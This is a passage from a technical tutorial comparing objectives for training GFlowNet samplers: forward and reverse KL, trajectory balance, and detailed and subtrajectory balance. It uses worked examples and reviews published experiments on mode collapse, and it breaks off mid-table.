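The size of that reward depends on how much target probability is missing. If a sampler drops some explanations and keeps the right proportions among the rest, its reverse KL is log(1/m), where m is the target probability of the explanations it keeps. The reverse KL is 0.69 if the sampler drops half the target probability, 0.11 if it drops a tenth and 0.01 if it drops a hundredth. The forward KL is infinite in all three cases.

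If either the forward or the reverse KL is below δ, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that every probability is within √(δ/2) of its target. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it presents this bound for forward KL as a guarantee of diversity that reverse KL cannot offer. A reverse KL of 0.02 keeps every probability within 0.1 of its target, so the sampler cannot miss a large mode, although it can miss a small one.

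Designers rarely know the reverse KL because the loss they see leaves out log Z. The lowest possible value of that loss is −log Z, which is also unknown. In the example, a sampler that always returns 11 has a loss of −3.89, and a perfect sampler has a loss of −4.61. A designer who did not know that Z is 100 could not tell from a loss stuck at −3.89 that the sampler was missing half the target.

### When the sampler cannot match the target

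Suppose the network chooses the two parts of the explanation independently, making the first part 1 with probability a and the second part 1 with probability b. If it can produce both 00 and 11, then it can also produce 01 and 10, whatever the values of a and b.

Under forward KL, the log-probability of an explanation is a sum of one term per part, so training can fit each part separately. The best fit makes each part 1 as often as the target does, which is half the time. Every explanation then gets probability 0.25, so half the draws are 01 or 10, which together have only 2% of the target probability.

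Under reverse KL, setting the gradient to zero gives log(a/(1 − a)) = (2b − 1) log 49 and the same equation with a and b exchanged. The divergence is lowest at two solutions, a = b = 0.976 and a = b = 0.024. The first puts a probability of about 0.95 on 11.

| Best independent sampler under | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
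| Reverse KL | 0.0006, 0.023, 0.023, 0.953 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The even split also satisfies the reverse-KL equations, but it is unstable, so a slight imbalance at the start of training tips the sampler towards 00 or 11. For the action that does harm only if 00 is true, the forward-KL fit lowers the estimated probability of harm from 0.49 to 0.25. The reverse-KL fit makes it 0.95 if the sampler tipped towards 00 and 0.0006 if it tipped towards 11.

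Reverse KL does not always narrow a restricted sampler. If 00 and 11 scored less than e² (about 7.4) times as much as 01 and 10, the even split would be the best independent sampler under reverse KL too, because the entropy gained by spreading out would outweigh the log-score lost on poor explanations.

If the second part can depend on the first, the sampler has three adjustable numbers: the probability that the first part is 1, the probability that the second is 1 when the first is 0, and the probability that the second is 1 when the first is 1. Setting them to 0.5, 0.02 and 0.98 reproduces the target exactly, so complete training leads to the same sampler with forward or reverse KL. The familiar contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering appears only if the network has too little capacity or training stops too soon.

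*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) is about training small language models to imitate larger ones. It notes that forward and reverse KL are equivalent only with sufficient capacity and exact optimization, which rarely hold in that setting. It also gives a reason to prefer reverse KL there: forward KL trains the small model to match the large one across the whole vocabulary, including a long tail of unlikely words that it lacks the capacity to fit.

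*A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) studies gradient flow on mixtures of Gaussians and finds that a sampler can collapse onto a few modes even when it can represent them all. It identifies two mechanisms, "mean alignment" and "vanishing weight". The second fits the calculation above, in which a mode's gradient shrinks with its probability.

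*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds a similar effect in a linear model, where the flow under reverse KL can settle at a stable point that lacks some of the modes. In flow matching, a different training method, the same bias slows learning instead.

### An exact comparison on 27 sequences

Dymetman's three-symbol experiment measures the compromise. The ideal target is the reference model restricted to correct sequences, those whose first and last symbols match. The bigram model cannot represent this target because it conditions only on the previous symbol. Since there are only 27 possible sequences, Dymetman could compute every probability and gradient exactly, without sampling noise.

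Reverse KL to this ideal target is infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake. He therefore used the target of KL-regularized training with β = 0.02, which leaves wrong sequences a minute probability, and compared the result with the bigram model that minimizes forward KL to the ideal target. The averages over eight random reference models were:

| Training objective | Share of draws that are correct | KL(ideal target \|\| model) |
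|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.02 | 0.996 | 5.86 |
| Forward KL | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The forward-KL model is trained to minimize the quantity in the last column, so it was bound to have the best score there. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, is a more neutral measure. It was 0.70 for the reverse-KL model and 0.36 for the closest bigram model Dymetman could find. But the forward-KL model gave up a lot of accuracy for its coverage. In his main run, it was correct 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%.

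The reverse-KL result follows from how heavily the objective penalizes incorrect draws. At β = 0.02, raising the share of correct draws by one percentage point lowers the reverse KL by 0.5, other things being equal. Abandoning half of the correct probability raises it by 0.69, so a gain of 1.4 percentage points in correctness is enough to offset the loss.

Limited capacity explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to it. For a bigram model to be always correct, the middle symbol must determine both the first and the last, so the model can produce at most three different sequences. One way is to copy the first symbol twice, which yields 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2 the trained model did roughly this, putting 97% of its probability on those three. They have about 51% of the ideal target's probability, so a model that kept them in proportion would have a reverse KL of about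 log(1/0.51), or 0.67. Any one of them alone would have a higher reverse KL. Yet at smaller β, training ended with almost everything on 000. Limited capacity can explain the loss of six sequences, but the other two were lost because optimization failed.

The model that collapsed despite having enough capacity collapsed much less when training started from a solution for a moderate β instead of from the reference model. Lowering β in stages is therefore an easy precaution when training with reverse KL.

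### Which errors a user can repair

If the score takes little compute, a user can often correct for a sampler that is too broad. A user of the forward-KL bigram model can run the checker and discard the 57% of draws that are wrong. In the independent-parts example, the user can weight each draw by R(x)/q(x), its score divided by its probability under the sampler. Draws of 00, 01, 10 and 11 from the even sampler have weights in the ratio 49 : 1 : 1 : 49, and the weighted share of 00 approaches the correct 0.49 as the number of draws grows. The same formula is formally correct for the reverse-KL sampler, but that sampler produces 00 only about once in 1,700 draws.

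This repair becomes impractical in large spaces. If an explanation consisted of 50 such pairs of parts, all independent, and one mismatched pair ruined it, the forward-KL sampler would get every pair right about once in 10^15 draws, and the reverse-KL sampler about 9% of the time. A narrow sampler that produces usable explanations may then be the better compromise for someone who needs good candidates. Its probabilities would still be badly wrong for every pair, so it would not suit someone who needs accurate probabilities.

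### Estimating forward KL without samples from the target

Forward KL is an average over samples from the target, which are what the sampler is meant to produce. In some settings, these samples are already available. A small language model can learn from text that a large one generates. ALINE's training simulates parameters along with data, so the parameters are exact draws from the posterior for that data. But a score for molecules, or for explanations of one particular dataset, doesn't come with samples.

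The standard substitute is importance weighting. The network draws a batch from a distribution it can sample, often its own, and weights each draw by its score divided by the probability of drawing it. Since Z is unknown, it then divides the weights by their sum. Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues point out in *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) that these estimates are biased for a finite batch, and that their variance can increase with the mismatch between the target and the sampling distribution.

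This problem can be serious when the sampler has nearly lost a mode. Suppose the sampler gives probability 0.0001 to 00, 0.01 to each of 01 and 10, and the rest to 11, and draws batches of 100. In 99% of batches 00 does not appear, so the estimated target gives it zero probability and the update lowers its probability very slightly. In the remaining 1%, a single draw of 00 has a weight of 490,000, while each draw of 11 has a weight of about 50, so 00 gets about 99% of the estimated target, twice its correct share. Averaged over batches, the estimated gradient for 00 is about −0.01, while the true forward gradient is −0.49. The estimate is still roughly ten times the reverse gradient, but it comes from one very large update in about every hundred.

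For samplers that build explanations step by step, forward and reverse KL compare two distributions over trajectories. One comes from running the forward policy, and the other from choosing a finished explanation x with probability R(x)/Z and taking it apart with the backward policy. Malkin and colleagues note that the divergence between the distributions of finished explanations is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions. Reducing the trajectory divergence therefore lowers an upper bound on the divergence over finished explanations.

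*A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues, 2022) derives four gradients, one for each combination of policy (forward or backward) and KL direction (forward or reverse). The gradients of forward KL for the forward policy and of reverse KL for the backward policy are simple. In both cases, the policy learns to give high probability to trajectories sampled from the other distribution. The other two require a score-function estimator, which multiplies the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability by its log-ratio and can be very noisy.

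Wake-sleep, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995, uses the simple pair, training the forward policy with forward KL and the backward policy with reverse KL. Reverse wake-sleep swaps the two. Wake-sleep avoids the noisy estimator, but its forward policy must learn from trajectories that end in draws from the target. Without such draws, it too depends on importance weights.

Malkin and colleagues compared these methods on a 128 × 128 grid with four flat, widely separated modes. Forward KL and wake-sleep found the four modes faster than the other methods. They then settled in a local minimum and fitted the modes imprecisely, with uneven probability where it should have been flat.

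On a molecule task, the space is too large to compute the target distribution, so samplers were evaluated by the correlation between a molecule's log score and its log probability under the sampler, which would be 1 for a perfect sampler. For forward KL and wake-sleep, trained on exploratory trajectories with importance weights, the correlation did not exceed 0.1 in any setting tried.

Importance weights are the likely cause, because they also made reverse KL worse. When the team fitted posteriors over causal graphs with four variables, reverse KL ended at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.125 from the exact posterior with the sampler's own trajectories, but at 0.605 with exploratory trajectories and importance weights.

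Zimmermann and colleagues propose a compromise, a weighted sum of the two divergences, which is also zero only at the target. With equal weights, the exact gradient for 00 at probability 0.0001 would be about −0.25, nearly all of it from the forward KL term, which needs target samples.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) avoids sampling the target by working within a group of answers that a language model has just produced. It converts their rewards into a target distribution over the group, then trains the model to match that distribution. Forward KL is the ideal objective, but the method minimizes a squared error instead for numerical stability. It can correct the proportions among answers that the model already gives. But an answer with probability 0.0001 appears in only about one in 600 groups of 16, and the target distributions for the other groups omit it.

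### Forward KL that missed half the modes

Feng and colleagues show that an estimated forward KL can completely lose the property that makes forward KL attractive. They trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one and can compute the exact probability density of each. They had no samples from the target, so at each step they substituted the flow's own draws, reweighted towards the target and moved a little with MCMC.

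Two of the test problems have four modes in a plane. In Himmelblau, all four lie well outside the region where the flow starts. In Sparse, two lie near the centre and two in opposite corners. The flow trained with forward KL found only two modes on each problem. Coverage, the share of reference points with a sample from the flow close by, was 0.52 on Himmelblau and 0.53 on Sparse. Coverage was complete on a third problem, whose two modes were within reach from the start. Each figure comes from a single training run.

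Another test used a lattice model from physics with two wells, the smaller of which should hold about 13% of the probability. Forward KL collapsed onto a single well in all six runs, and in one run it was the smaller well.

Exact forward KL would be infinite for a sampler that gave these modes no probability, and very large for one that gave them almost none. The estimate stayed low because the samples used to represent the target came from MCMC chains started at the sampler's own draws. MCMC moves that are too short to cross between modes cannot add a mode that the draws lack.

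Effective sample size, a common diagnostic, did not reveal the problem. It measures how even the importance weights are, and a value near 1 suggests a good fit. It was 0.98 on Himmelblau and 0.91 on Sparse. The independent-parts example shows how this can happen. The reverse-KL sampler's true effective sample size in that example is about 0.002 per draw. But 94% of batches of 100 draws contain no 00, and the weights in those batches are so even that the estimate is typically above 0.99.

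To recover the missing modes, Feng and colleagues scattered starting points widely with random noise, moved each one downhill in energy to the nearest basin and let it wander there briefly. They then added penalties to the forward KL that push the log-ratio between target and sampler towards a constant, both on the substitute target samples and on a mixture of the new points and the flow's own draws. Coverage rose to 1 on both planar problems, and the smaller well in the lattice model received between 12.7% and 13.2% of the probability after reweighting.

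The new points mattered more than the change of formula. With the penalty on the substitute target samples alone, coverage stayed at 0.52 on Himmelblau and fell to 0.23 on Sparse. A sampler trained with a divergence that penalizes missing modes even more than forward KL also missed half the modes on both problems, though the team ran it without the store of past samples that the divergence's inventors use.

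They rely on the gradient of the energy to find new points. Causal graphs, programs and written theories are discrete and have no such gradient, so a sampler of these explanations needs another way to find new modes.

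## Training with trajectory balance

Forward KL requires samples from the target, which are rarely available, and reverse KL gives only a weak signal about a mode that the sampler rarely samples. GFlowNet researchers usually instead penalize the network for violating an equation that holds along every trajectory of a sampler that matches the target. Trajectory balance covers a whole trajectory in one such equation. It needs only scores, not samples from the target, and it is minimized when the sampler matches the target exactly. But when the sampler trains on its own trajectories, trajectory balance gives the forward policy the same signal as reverse KL.

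### The condition

Let τ be a trajectory that ends at the explanation x. P_F(τ) is the product of the forward policy's probabilities along it, and P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward policy's probabilities for retracing it from x to the empty start. The trajectory balance condition is

Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x).

In the pipe analogy, both sides of the equation are the flow along the whole trajectory. The left side is calculated from the start of the trajectory and the right side from the end.

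For the builder with two routes to 11 and one route to each of the other explanations, the only route to 00 has backward probability 1. The condition is then 100 × P_F = 49 × 1, so the forward policy must follow that route with probability 0.49. If the backward policy gives each route to 11 a probability of 0.5, the forward policy must follow each with probability 49 × 0.5/100 = 0.245. Together, the two routes produce 11 with its target probability of 0.49.

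To prove the general case, we sum the condition over all trajectories that end at a given explanation x. The forward probabilities sum to q(x), the sampler's probability of producing x. The backward probabilities sum to 1, because every backward walk from x reaches the empty start by exactly one route. So Z q(x) = R(x). Summing this over all explanations shows that Z must be the sum of the scores, so q(x) = R(x)/Z.

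The proof works for any backward policy. If the backward policy gave the two routes to 11 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the forward policy would have to follow them with probabilities 0.441 and 0.049, which still add up to 0.49. Designers can therefore fix the backward policy, usually by making all predecessors equally likely, or train it together with the forward policy. Fixing it leaves exactly one correct forward policy, but training it allows many, some of which are easier for a network to represent.

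### The loss and the training loop

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned the condition into a loss. Since nobody knows Z in advance, the network learns an estimate of it, Z′, as one extra number. The balance error of a trajectory is the logarithm of the left side divided by the right:

e(τ) = log Z′ + log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ | x).

The loss is e(τ)². A positive error means that the sampler follows the trajectory too often, and a negative error means that it follows it too rarely. Training repeats four steps:

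1. Draw a trajectory from the forward policy, or from a more exploratory version of it.
2. Calculate the score of the finished explanation and the balance error.
3. Treat the trajectory as fixed data and calculate the gradient of the squared error.
4. Adjust the forward policy, log Z′ and, if it is trained, the backward policy.

Earlier GFlowNet losses checked the balance at a single state or a single step, so a newly found high score affected the early steps only after many updates. A trajectory balance update adjusts every step of the trajectory at once. On a 64 × 64 grid, Whitammer and colleagues found that training was much faster with a learned backward policy than with a fixed one. The network tended to settle on a simple order, taking all its steps in one direction before any in the other.

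The learning rate for log Z′ was much higher than for the policies, 0.1 against 0.001 on the grids. The highest policy rate tested that did not make the sampler collapse quickly onto a few modes was 0.001. The loss has the same minimum at any learning rate, so the collapse at higher rates came from the path that training took.

### Why it shares a gradient with reverse KL

Malkin and colleagues proved that when all the training trajectories come from the sampler itself, the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss for the forward policy is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL between trajectory distributions. Zimmermann and colleagues derived the same result independently.

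Write g(τ) for the gradient of log P_F(τ) with respect to the forward policy's parameters. It is the only part of the balance error that depends on them, so the gradient of e(τ)² is 2 e(τ) g(τ). Averaged over the sampler's own trajectories, this gives

expected trajectory balance gradient = 2 × average of e(τ) g(τ).

The reverse KL is the average of c(τ) + log Z over the same trajectories, where c(τ) = log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ | x) is the balance error without the log Z′ term. A change in the parameters alters both c(τ) and the probabilities that weight it. The first effect contributes the average of g(τ), which is zero because the probabilities of all trajectories must still add up to one. The second contributes the average of c(τ) g(τ). Adding the constant log Z′ to c(τ) changes nothing, again because g(τ) averages to zero. So

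reverse KL gradient = average of e(τ) g(τ),

which is half of the trajectory balance gradient. The result holds for any value of Z′, right or wrong.

The earlier example of a sampler with probability 0.97 on 11 and 0.01 on each of the other explanations confirms this. When log Z′ minimizes the average loss, the balance error of 00 is −4.5. The expected gradient for its logit is then 2 × 0.01 × (−4.5) = −0.09, twice the reverse KL gradient of −0.045.

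### Log Z as a baseline

Z′ does not affect the average gradient, but it greatly affects the noise. Suppose the sampler already matches the target, but log Z′ is still at zero, where Malkin and colleagues start it. Every trajectory then has a balance error of −log 100, or −4.6. A draw of 00 gives a gradient of −4.7 for the logit of 00, and any other draw gives +4.5. These gradients average to zero, but each update still pushes the sampler away from the target. Once Z′ reaches 100, the error is zero on every draw and the updates stop.

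Statisticians call a constant that reduces noise in this way a baseline or control variate. Trajectory balance learns its baseline. The loss is quadratic in log Z′, so a gradient step with learning rate η/2 moves log Z′ a fraction η of the way to the value that makes the current error zero. Over many steps, log Z′ becomes a running average of −c(τ). Reverse KL with a running-average baseline has the same update for the forward policy, apart from the factor of two.

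Zimmermann and colleagues tried replacing the learned baseline with an estimate from the other trajectories in the batch. They compared the two on the Ising model, a physics model of interacting spins on a grid, at ten interaction strengths and found no significant difference.

A running average of log Z estimates from the sampler's own trajectories settles at the true log Z minus the reverse KL between trajectory distributions. It can't reveal what those trajectories leave out. If the sampler always returns 11, the learned Z′ is 49, and nothing in training shows that the correct value is 100.

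### The backward policy follows a different gradient

Reverse KL trains the backward policy by raising the probability of every trajectory the sampler draws. The probabilities of the trajectories to x must add up to one, so the backward policy ends up with the same proportions among them as the sampler. Trajectory balance multiplies each of these updates by twice the balance error, so it raises the backward probability of trajectories the sampler takes too often and lowers it for those the sampler takes too rarely.

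The sampled trajectories do not depend on the backward policy, so the expected gradient for that policy is the gradient of the average squared error. Malkin and colleagues write this as the gradient of an average squared log-ratio plus a multiple of the reverse KL, where the multiple is zero if Z′ is correct. The squared log-ratio is not a proper divergence because the function that defines it is not convex when the ratio is large.

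In practice, that failure can let a learned backward policy partly hide a shortage that the forward policy ought to correct. Suppose the sampler reaches 11 by route A with probability 0.04 and by route B with probability 0.01, when the total should be 0.49, and Z′ is 100. Reverse KL would set the backward probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves both routes with a balance error of −2.3. Trajectory balance can get a lower average squared error by setting them to about 0.09 and 0.91. Route A is then almost balanced, and nearly all of the error falls on route B, which the sampler seldom takes. The average error on these routes, weighted by how often the sampler takes them, shrinks from −0.114 to −0.042, which weakens the pressure to produce 11 more often.

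### A small loss with half the target missing

The forward policy's expected gradient is the same as that of reverse KL, so it pushes the policy toward a missing mode just as weakly. The next table continues the example in which 01 and 10 have probability 0.01 each and probability moves from 00 to 11. Log Z′ is at its optimal value throughout.

| Sampler's probability of 00 | Balance error of 00 | Expected gradient for 00 | Average loss on the sampler's own draws |
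|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.5 | −0.09 | 0.215 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | −0.0018 | 0.018 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | −0.00003 | 0.010 |

The balance error of 00 grows, as it should, but the sampler draws 00 so rarely that the error adds little to the average loss. That average falls by a factor of more than 20 while the sampler gets worse. Almost all of the loss in the last row comes from 01 and 10, which the sampler draws only about half as often as it should relative to 11. If a sampler never produced 00 but kept the other three in the right proportions, and Z′ were 51, its loss would be zero on every trajectory it drew.

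This does not contradict the proof, which requires the condition to hold on every trajectory, including those the sampler never takes. Whitammer and colleagues therefore require a training policy that gives every trajectory some probability. A network's forward policy normally does so, but a trajectory with a probability of one in a million satisfies this requirement and will probably never appear in a training run of 100,000 trajectories.

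It also matters that the third step of the training loop treats the trajectories as fixed. If training minimized the last column of the table directly, accounting for how the forward policy affects which trajectories are drawn, the gradient for 00 in the first row would be about +0.11. Training would then lower the probability of 00, because the easiest way to avoid the large error from 00 is to stop drawing it.

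Reverse KL is an average over the sampler's own draws, so using trajectories from another source requires importance weights. Trajectory balance does not need them, because its squared error is zero at the target whichever trajectories are used. If the training data regularly included 00, the correction would grow as the balance error on 00 grew.

### Four modes on a 128 × 128 grid

Malkin and colleagues compared trajectory balance with four KL-based methods on a grid of 16,384 cells. The sampler starts in one corner, and at each step it either increases one of its two coordinates by one or stops. Cells score 0.001 except in four square regions near the corners, where the outer cells score 0.501 and the peak cells score 2.501. Each region should receive about a quarter of the samples, so a sampler that missed one region but sampled all other cells in proportion to their scores would have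 a reverse KL of only 0.29.

Reaching a second region takes at least 96 steps. A policy that chose uniformly among the two moves and stopping would get that far about once in 10^17 attempts. Training on samples from only the nearest region also makes the sampler more likely to stop there, so much of the difficulty is exploration.

The team tuned each method separately and trained it five times on a million trajectories, with a learned backward policy. Forward KL and wake-sleep were the quickest to find all four regions but fitted them unevenly. Reverse wake-sleep, which trains the forward policy with reverse KL, found all four when it used exploratory trajectories, but also fitted them unevenly. Plain reverse KL is the only method the paper does not report as finding all four. Trajectory balance found all four, fitted them precisely, and ended with a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from the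 target. Exploratory trajectories helped all the methods, but helped trajectory balance most.

The shared gradient seems to rule out such an advantage over reverse KL. With exploratory trajectories, the advantage is easy to explain because the equivalence no longer applies and reverse KL needs importance weights, which add noise. With the sampler's own trajectories, noise from a poor baseline is an unlikely cause, because the team also tried a running-average baseline for reverse KL, the same kind that trajectory balance learns, and used whichever worked better.

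That leaves the backward policy as the most likely source. The equivalence holds only for the forward policy's gradient under a given backward policy. If the two methods train the backward policy differently, they fit the forward policy to different distributions over routes. When the team fixed the backward policy in other experiments, most of the gap disappeared. On posteriors over causal graphs with four variables, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.123 for trajectory balance and 0.125 for reverse KL, both trained on the sampler's own trajectories. With five variables, the values were 0.277 and 0.306, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two were also close on molecules, though reverse KL was more sensitive to the learning rate.

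These are poor fits for both methods, because the divergence cannot exceed 0.69. Exploratory trajectories greatly improved trajectory balance. The two methods therefore failed together when they shared a gradient. They also did equally well on easier grids, where the cells between the modes scored 0.1 and reverse KL crossed them easily.

Running the large grid with a fixed backward policy would test the explanation directly, but the paper does not report such a run. The theory also does not settle which method's backward policy should help more, since trajectory balance weakened the signal in the example with routes A and B. The grid result is good evidence that trajectory balance can work better in practice, but weak evidence that it inherently covers modes better.

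### Better gradient estimates for the divergences

da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita (2024), in *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, argue that the earlier comparison was unfair to KL. In their view, biased or noisy gradient estimates may have caused much of the apparent advantage of trajectory balance.

For reverse KL, they take each trajectory's log-ratio c(τ), subtract a leave-one-out baseline (the average log-ratio of the other trajectories in the batch), and multiply the result by g(τ). Because the trajectories are independent, this reduces noise without adding bias. For some other divergences, the gradient has an additional term, which they stabilize by subtracting a multiple of g(τ), with the multiple estimated from the batch. For forward KL, they apply importance weights to the sampler's own trajectories. These corrections considerably reduced gradient variance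 and made reverse KL training much faster.

They then compared the objectives on four tasks, using the same amount of compute for each. The figures are errors, so lower is better. The first three columns show the total absolute difference between the sampler's probabilities and the target's, and the last shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Objective | Evolutionary trees | Sequences | Sets | Mixture of nine Gaussians |
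|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Forward KL | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Reverse KL did at least as well as trajectory balance on every task, which refutes any general claim that balance losses are superior. Two other divergences, from the Rényi and Tsallis families, did about as well as forward KL on the discrete tasks and fell between forward KL and the other objectives on the Gaussians. Each figure is an average over only three runs, and forward KL's result on the Gaussians varied by about 0.1 between runs.

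The Gaussian column is the most relevant to missing modes. Trajectory balance and reverse KL had the same error there, and forward KL had less than a third of it. Da Silva and colleagues extend the gradient equivalence to continuous spaces such as this one, and the equivalence predicts the matching errors. Forward KL worked here even with importance weights, but the nine Gaussians lie close together in a plane, where a sampler's draws can easily reach all of them.

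On sequences and sets, reverse KL did better than trajectory balance despite having the same expected gradient. This could be because log Z′ adjusts slowly. The sets task has about 600 million possible sets, so log Z would be about 20 if typical scores were near 1. With the team's optimizer and learning rate, log Z′ moves by roughly 0.1 per update. Starting from zero, it would need about 200 updates to reach 20, which is a large part of training if each of the 512 epochs was one update. A leave-one-out baseline is close to the right value from the first batch.

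Their criticism of the earlier estimates is only partly convincing. They object that Malkin and colleagues averaged the baseline over the whole batch, including the trajectory whose gradient it was meant to correct. This does bias the estimate, but Zimmermann and colleagues show that it only multiplies the leave-one-out estimate by (S − 1)/S for a batch of S trajectories. With the batches of 64 used on the grid, the gradient points in the same direction but is 1.6% too small, which has little effect with the optimizers in these experiments.

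The objection to importance weights is stronger. It applies to forward KL and to every KL method trained on exploratory trajectories, and Malkin and colleagues blamed these weights for reverse KL's poor results in that setting. But reverse KL needs no importance weights when it trains on the sampler's own trajectories. da Silva and colleagues did not repeat the grid experiment, so their results do not explain the gap between the two objectives on the grid.

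### The same objective as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leads to the same result. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) reward the sampler with the logarithm of the backward probability at each step and with log R(x) at the end, and add an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1. They prove that, for a fixed backward policy, the policy with the highest expected total, including the entropy bonus, is the GFlowNet's forward policy. For any policy, this expected total equals log Z minus the policy's reverse KL from the target distribution over trajectories. Training with trajectory balance on the sampler's own trajectories is then an ordinary policy gradient method that reinforces trajectories whose total exceeds a baseline of log Z′.

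The coefficient λ determines whether the sampler produces objects in proportion to their scores. The best policy follows each trajectory with probability proportional to (R(x) P_B(τ | x)) raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, the two routes to 11 each get a weight of (49 × 0.5)², or about 600, and the single route to 00 gets 49² = 2,401. The sampler would therefore produce 00 twice as often as 11, although both score 49. Multiplying the step rewards by λ removes this bias, but the scores are still raised to the power 1/λ, so a coefficient below 1 sharpens the target.

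PPO did badly in the first GFlowNet experiments, but Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those experiments ran it with a coefficient below 1. When they set the rewards and the coefficient correctly, Munchausen DQN, a reinforcement learning method, converged faster than trajectory balance on grids with a fixed backward policy. It also found more distinct high-scoring molecules.

The coefficient also complicates a comparison in the original trajectory balance paper. Whitammer and colleagues generated peptides, short proteins, that a classifier rated as likely to kill microbes. Among the 100 best from each method, two peptides differed by an average of 18.4 edits for trajectory balance and 7.3 for a reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus. The bonus had a coefficient of 0.01, while the GFlowNet sampled in proportion to the cube of the score. If the reinforcement learning reward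 was the logarithm of the score, its target was proportional to the 100th power of the score. If the reward was the score itself, a peptide scoring 0.1 higher was about 22,000 times as likely under the target. Either target is far narrower than the GFlowNet's, so even perfect training should have produced less variety. A narrower target should also have produced better peptides, but the reinforcement learning method's best 100 averaged 0.79 on the classifier, against 0.85 for trajectory balance, so it had evidently settled on peptides that were not the best available.

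## Choosing detailed balance or subtrajectory balance instead

A trajectory balance update adjusts every step of a trajectory by the same error, even if only one step was wrong. This makes training noisy when trajectories are long. Detailed balance and subtrajectory balance divide the trajectory into shorter pieces and calculate an error for each. They need an estimate of the total score of the complete explanations that each partial explanation can lead to, and a wrong estimate can hide a missing mode.

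### One condition for each step

Let F(s) be the network's estimate of the flow through a partial explanation s. Detailed balance requires every step from s to s′ to satisfy

F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′).

F equals the learned total Z′ at the empty start and the score R(x) at a finished explanation x. In the example with scores 49, 1, 1 and 49, suppose the sampler fills in the left part first, so that every backward probability is 1. The correct flows are then 100 at the start and 50 after a first 0 or a first 1. The step from the start to 0 balances because 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the step from 0 to 00 balances because 50 × 0.98 = 49.

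The balance error of a step is the log-ratio of the two sides:

d = log F(s) + log P_F(s′ | s) − log F(s′) − log P_B(s | s′).

Training minimizes d². When we add the errors along a trajectory, each intermediate flow appears once with a minus sign, at the end of one step, and once with a plus sign, at the start of the next. These terms cancel and leave

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = log Z′ + log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ | x),

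which is the trajectory balance error. If every step balances, so does every trajectory, and the sampler matches its target.

Trajectory balance squares the sum of the step errors, while detailed balance sums their squares. Step errors of +3 and −3 cancel in trajectory balance but contribute 18 to detailed balance. However, detailed balance penalizes many small errors of the same sign only lightly, even though they add up. If each of 100 steps has an error of −0.05, the average detailed balance loss per step is only 0.0025, but the trajectory error is −5. If Z′ is correct, the sampler follows that trajectory about 148 times less often than it should.

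### Segments of every length

Subtrajectory balance applies the same condition to any stretch of a trajectory. Whitammer and colleagues first described it in terms of "hubs", the partial explanations for which the network estimates a flow. Detailed balance makes every partial explanation a hub, while trajectory balance uses only the empty explanation at the start.

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, turned this into a practical loss that uses every segment of each sampled trajectory. The error of a segment is the sum of its step errors. A segment of k steps gets a weight proportional to λ^k, and the loss is the weighted average of the squared errors. For a trajectory of two steps, this is

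(d₁² + d₂² + λ(d₁ + d₂)²)/(2 + λ).

As λ approaches zero, only single steps count, and the loss becomes detailed balance. At λ = 1, all segments have equal weight. As λ approaches infinity, the loss becomes trajectory balance.

The loss is very sensitive to λ when trajectories are long. For a 100-step trajectory, λ = 0.9 gives the full trajectory about 0.000003% of the total weight. With λ = 1.9, the full trajectory gets 22%, and all segments of at least 95 steps, including the full trajectory, together get more than 90%.

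A trajectory of 237 steps has 28,203 segments, but they add little computation because the network processes each partial explanation once and the rest is simple arithmetic on its outputs.

### Less noise, at the price of an estimate

The earlier sampler, which gives 0.97 to 11 and 0.01 to each of the others, chooses a first 0 with probability 0.02 and then picks either second part with probability 0.5. If Z′ is 100, the trajectory balance error is −3.9 when the draw ends at 00 and zero when it ends at 01, so the signal for the first choice depends on the second. Under detailed balance with the correct flow of 50, the first-step error is log(100 × 0.02/50) = −3.2 for both endings, so every draw that begins with 0 makes a first 0 more likely.

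Madan and colleagues compare this to temporal difference learning, in which a reinforcement learning agent updates its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. They also suggest that a network may generalize a flow, which is a single number, to new states faster than it generalizes a set of action probabilities.

The disadvantage is that the flow of 50 is unknown, and training may start from a bad estimate. Suppose the network estimates a flow of 1 after a first 0, a flow of 50 after a first 1, and a total of 51. It chooses 0 first with probability 1/51, and then a second 0 with probability 0.01. After a first 1, it chooses a second 1 with probability 0.98. Every trajectory is then balanced or nearly balanced except the one to 00, which the sampler draws on average once in 5,100 attempts.

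Suppose the sampler now draws 00. The first-step error is log(51 × (1/51)/1) = 0, and the second-step error is log(1 × 0.01/49) = −8.5. The detailed balance loss is the sum of the squares of these two errors. The next table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 0.1, with each logit and log flow as a separate parameter.

| After one update on 00 | Detailed balance | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|
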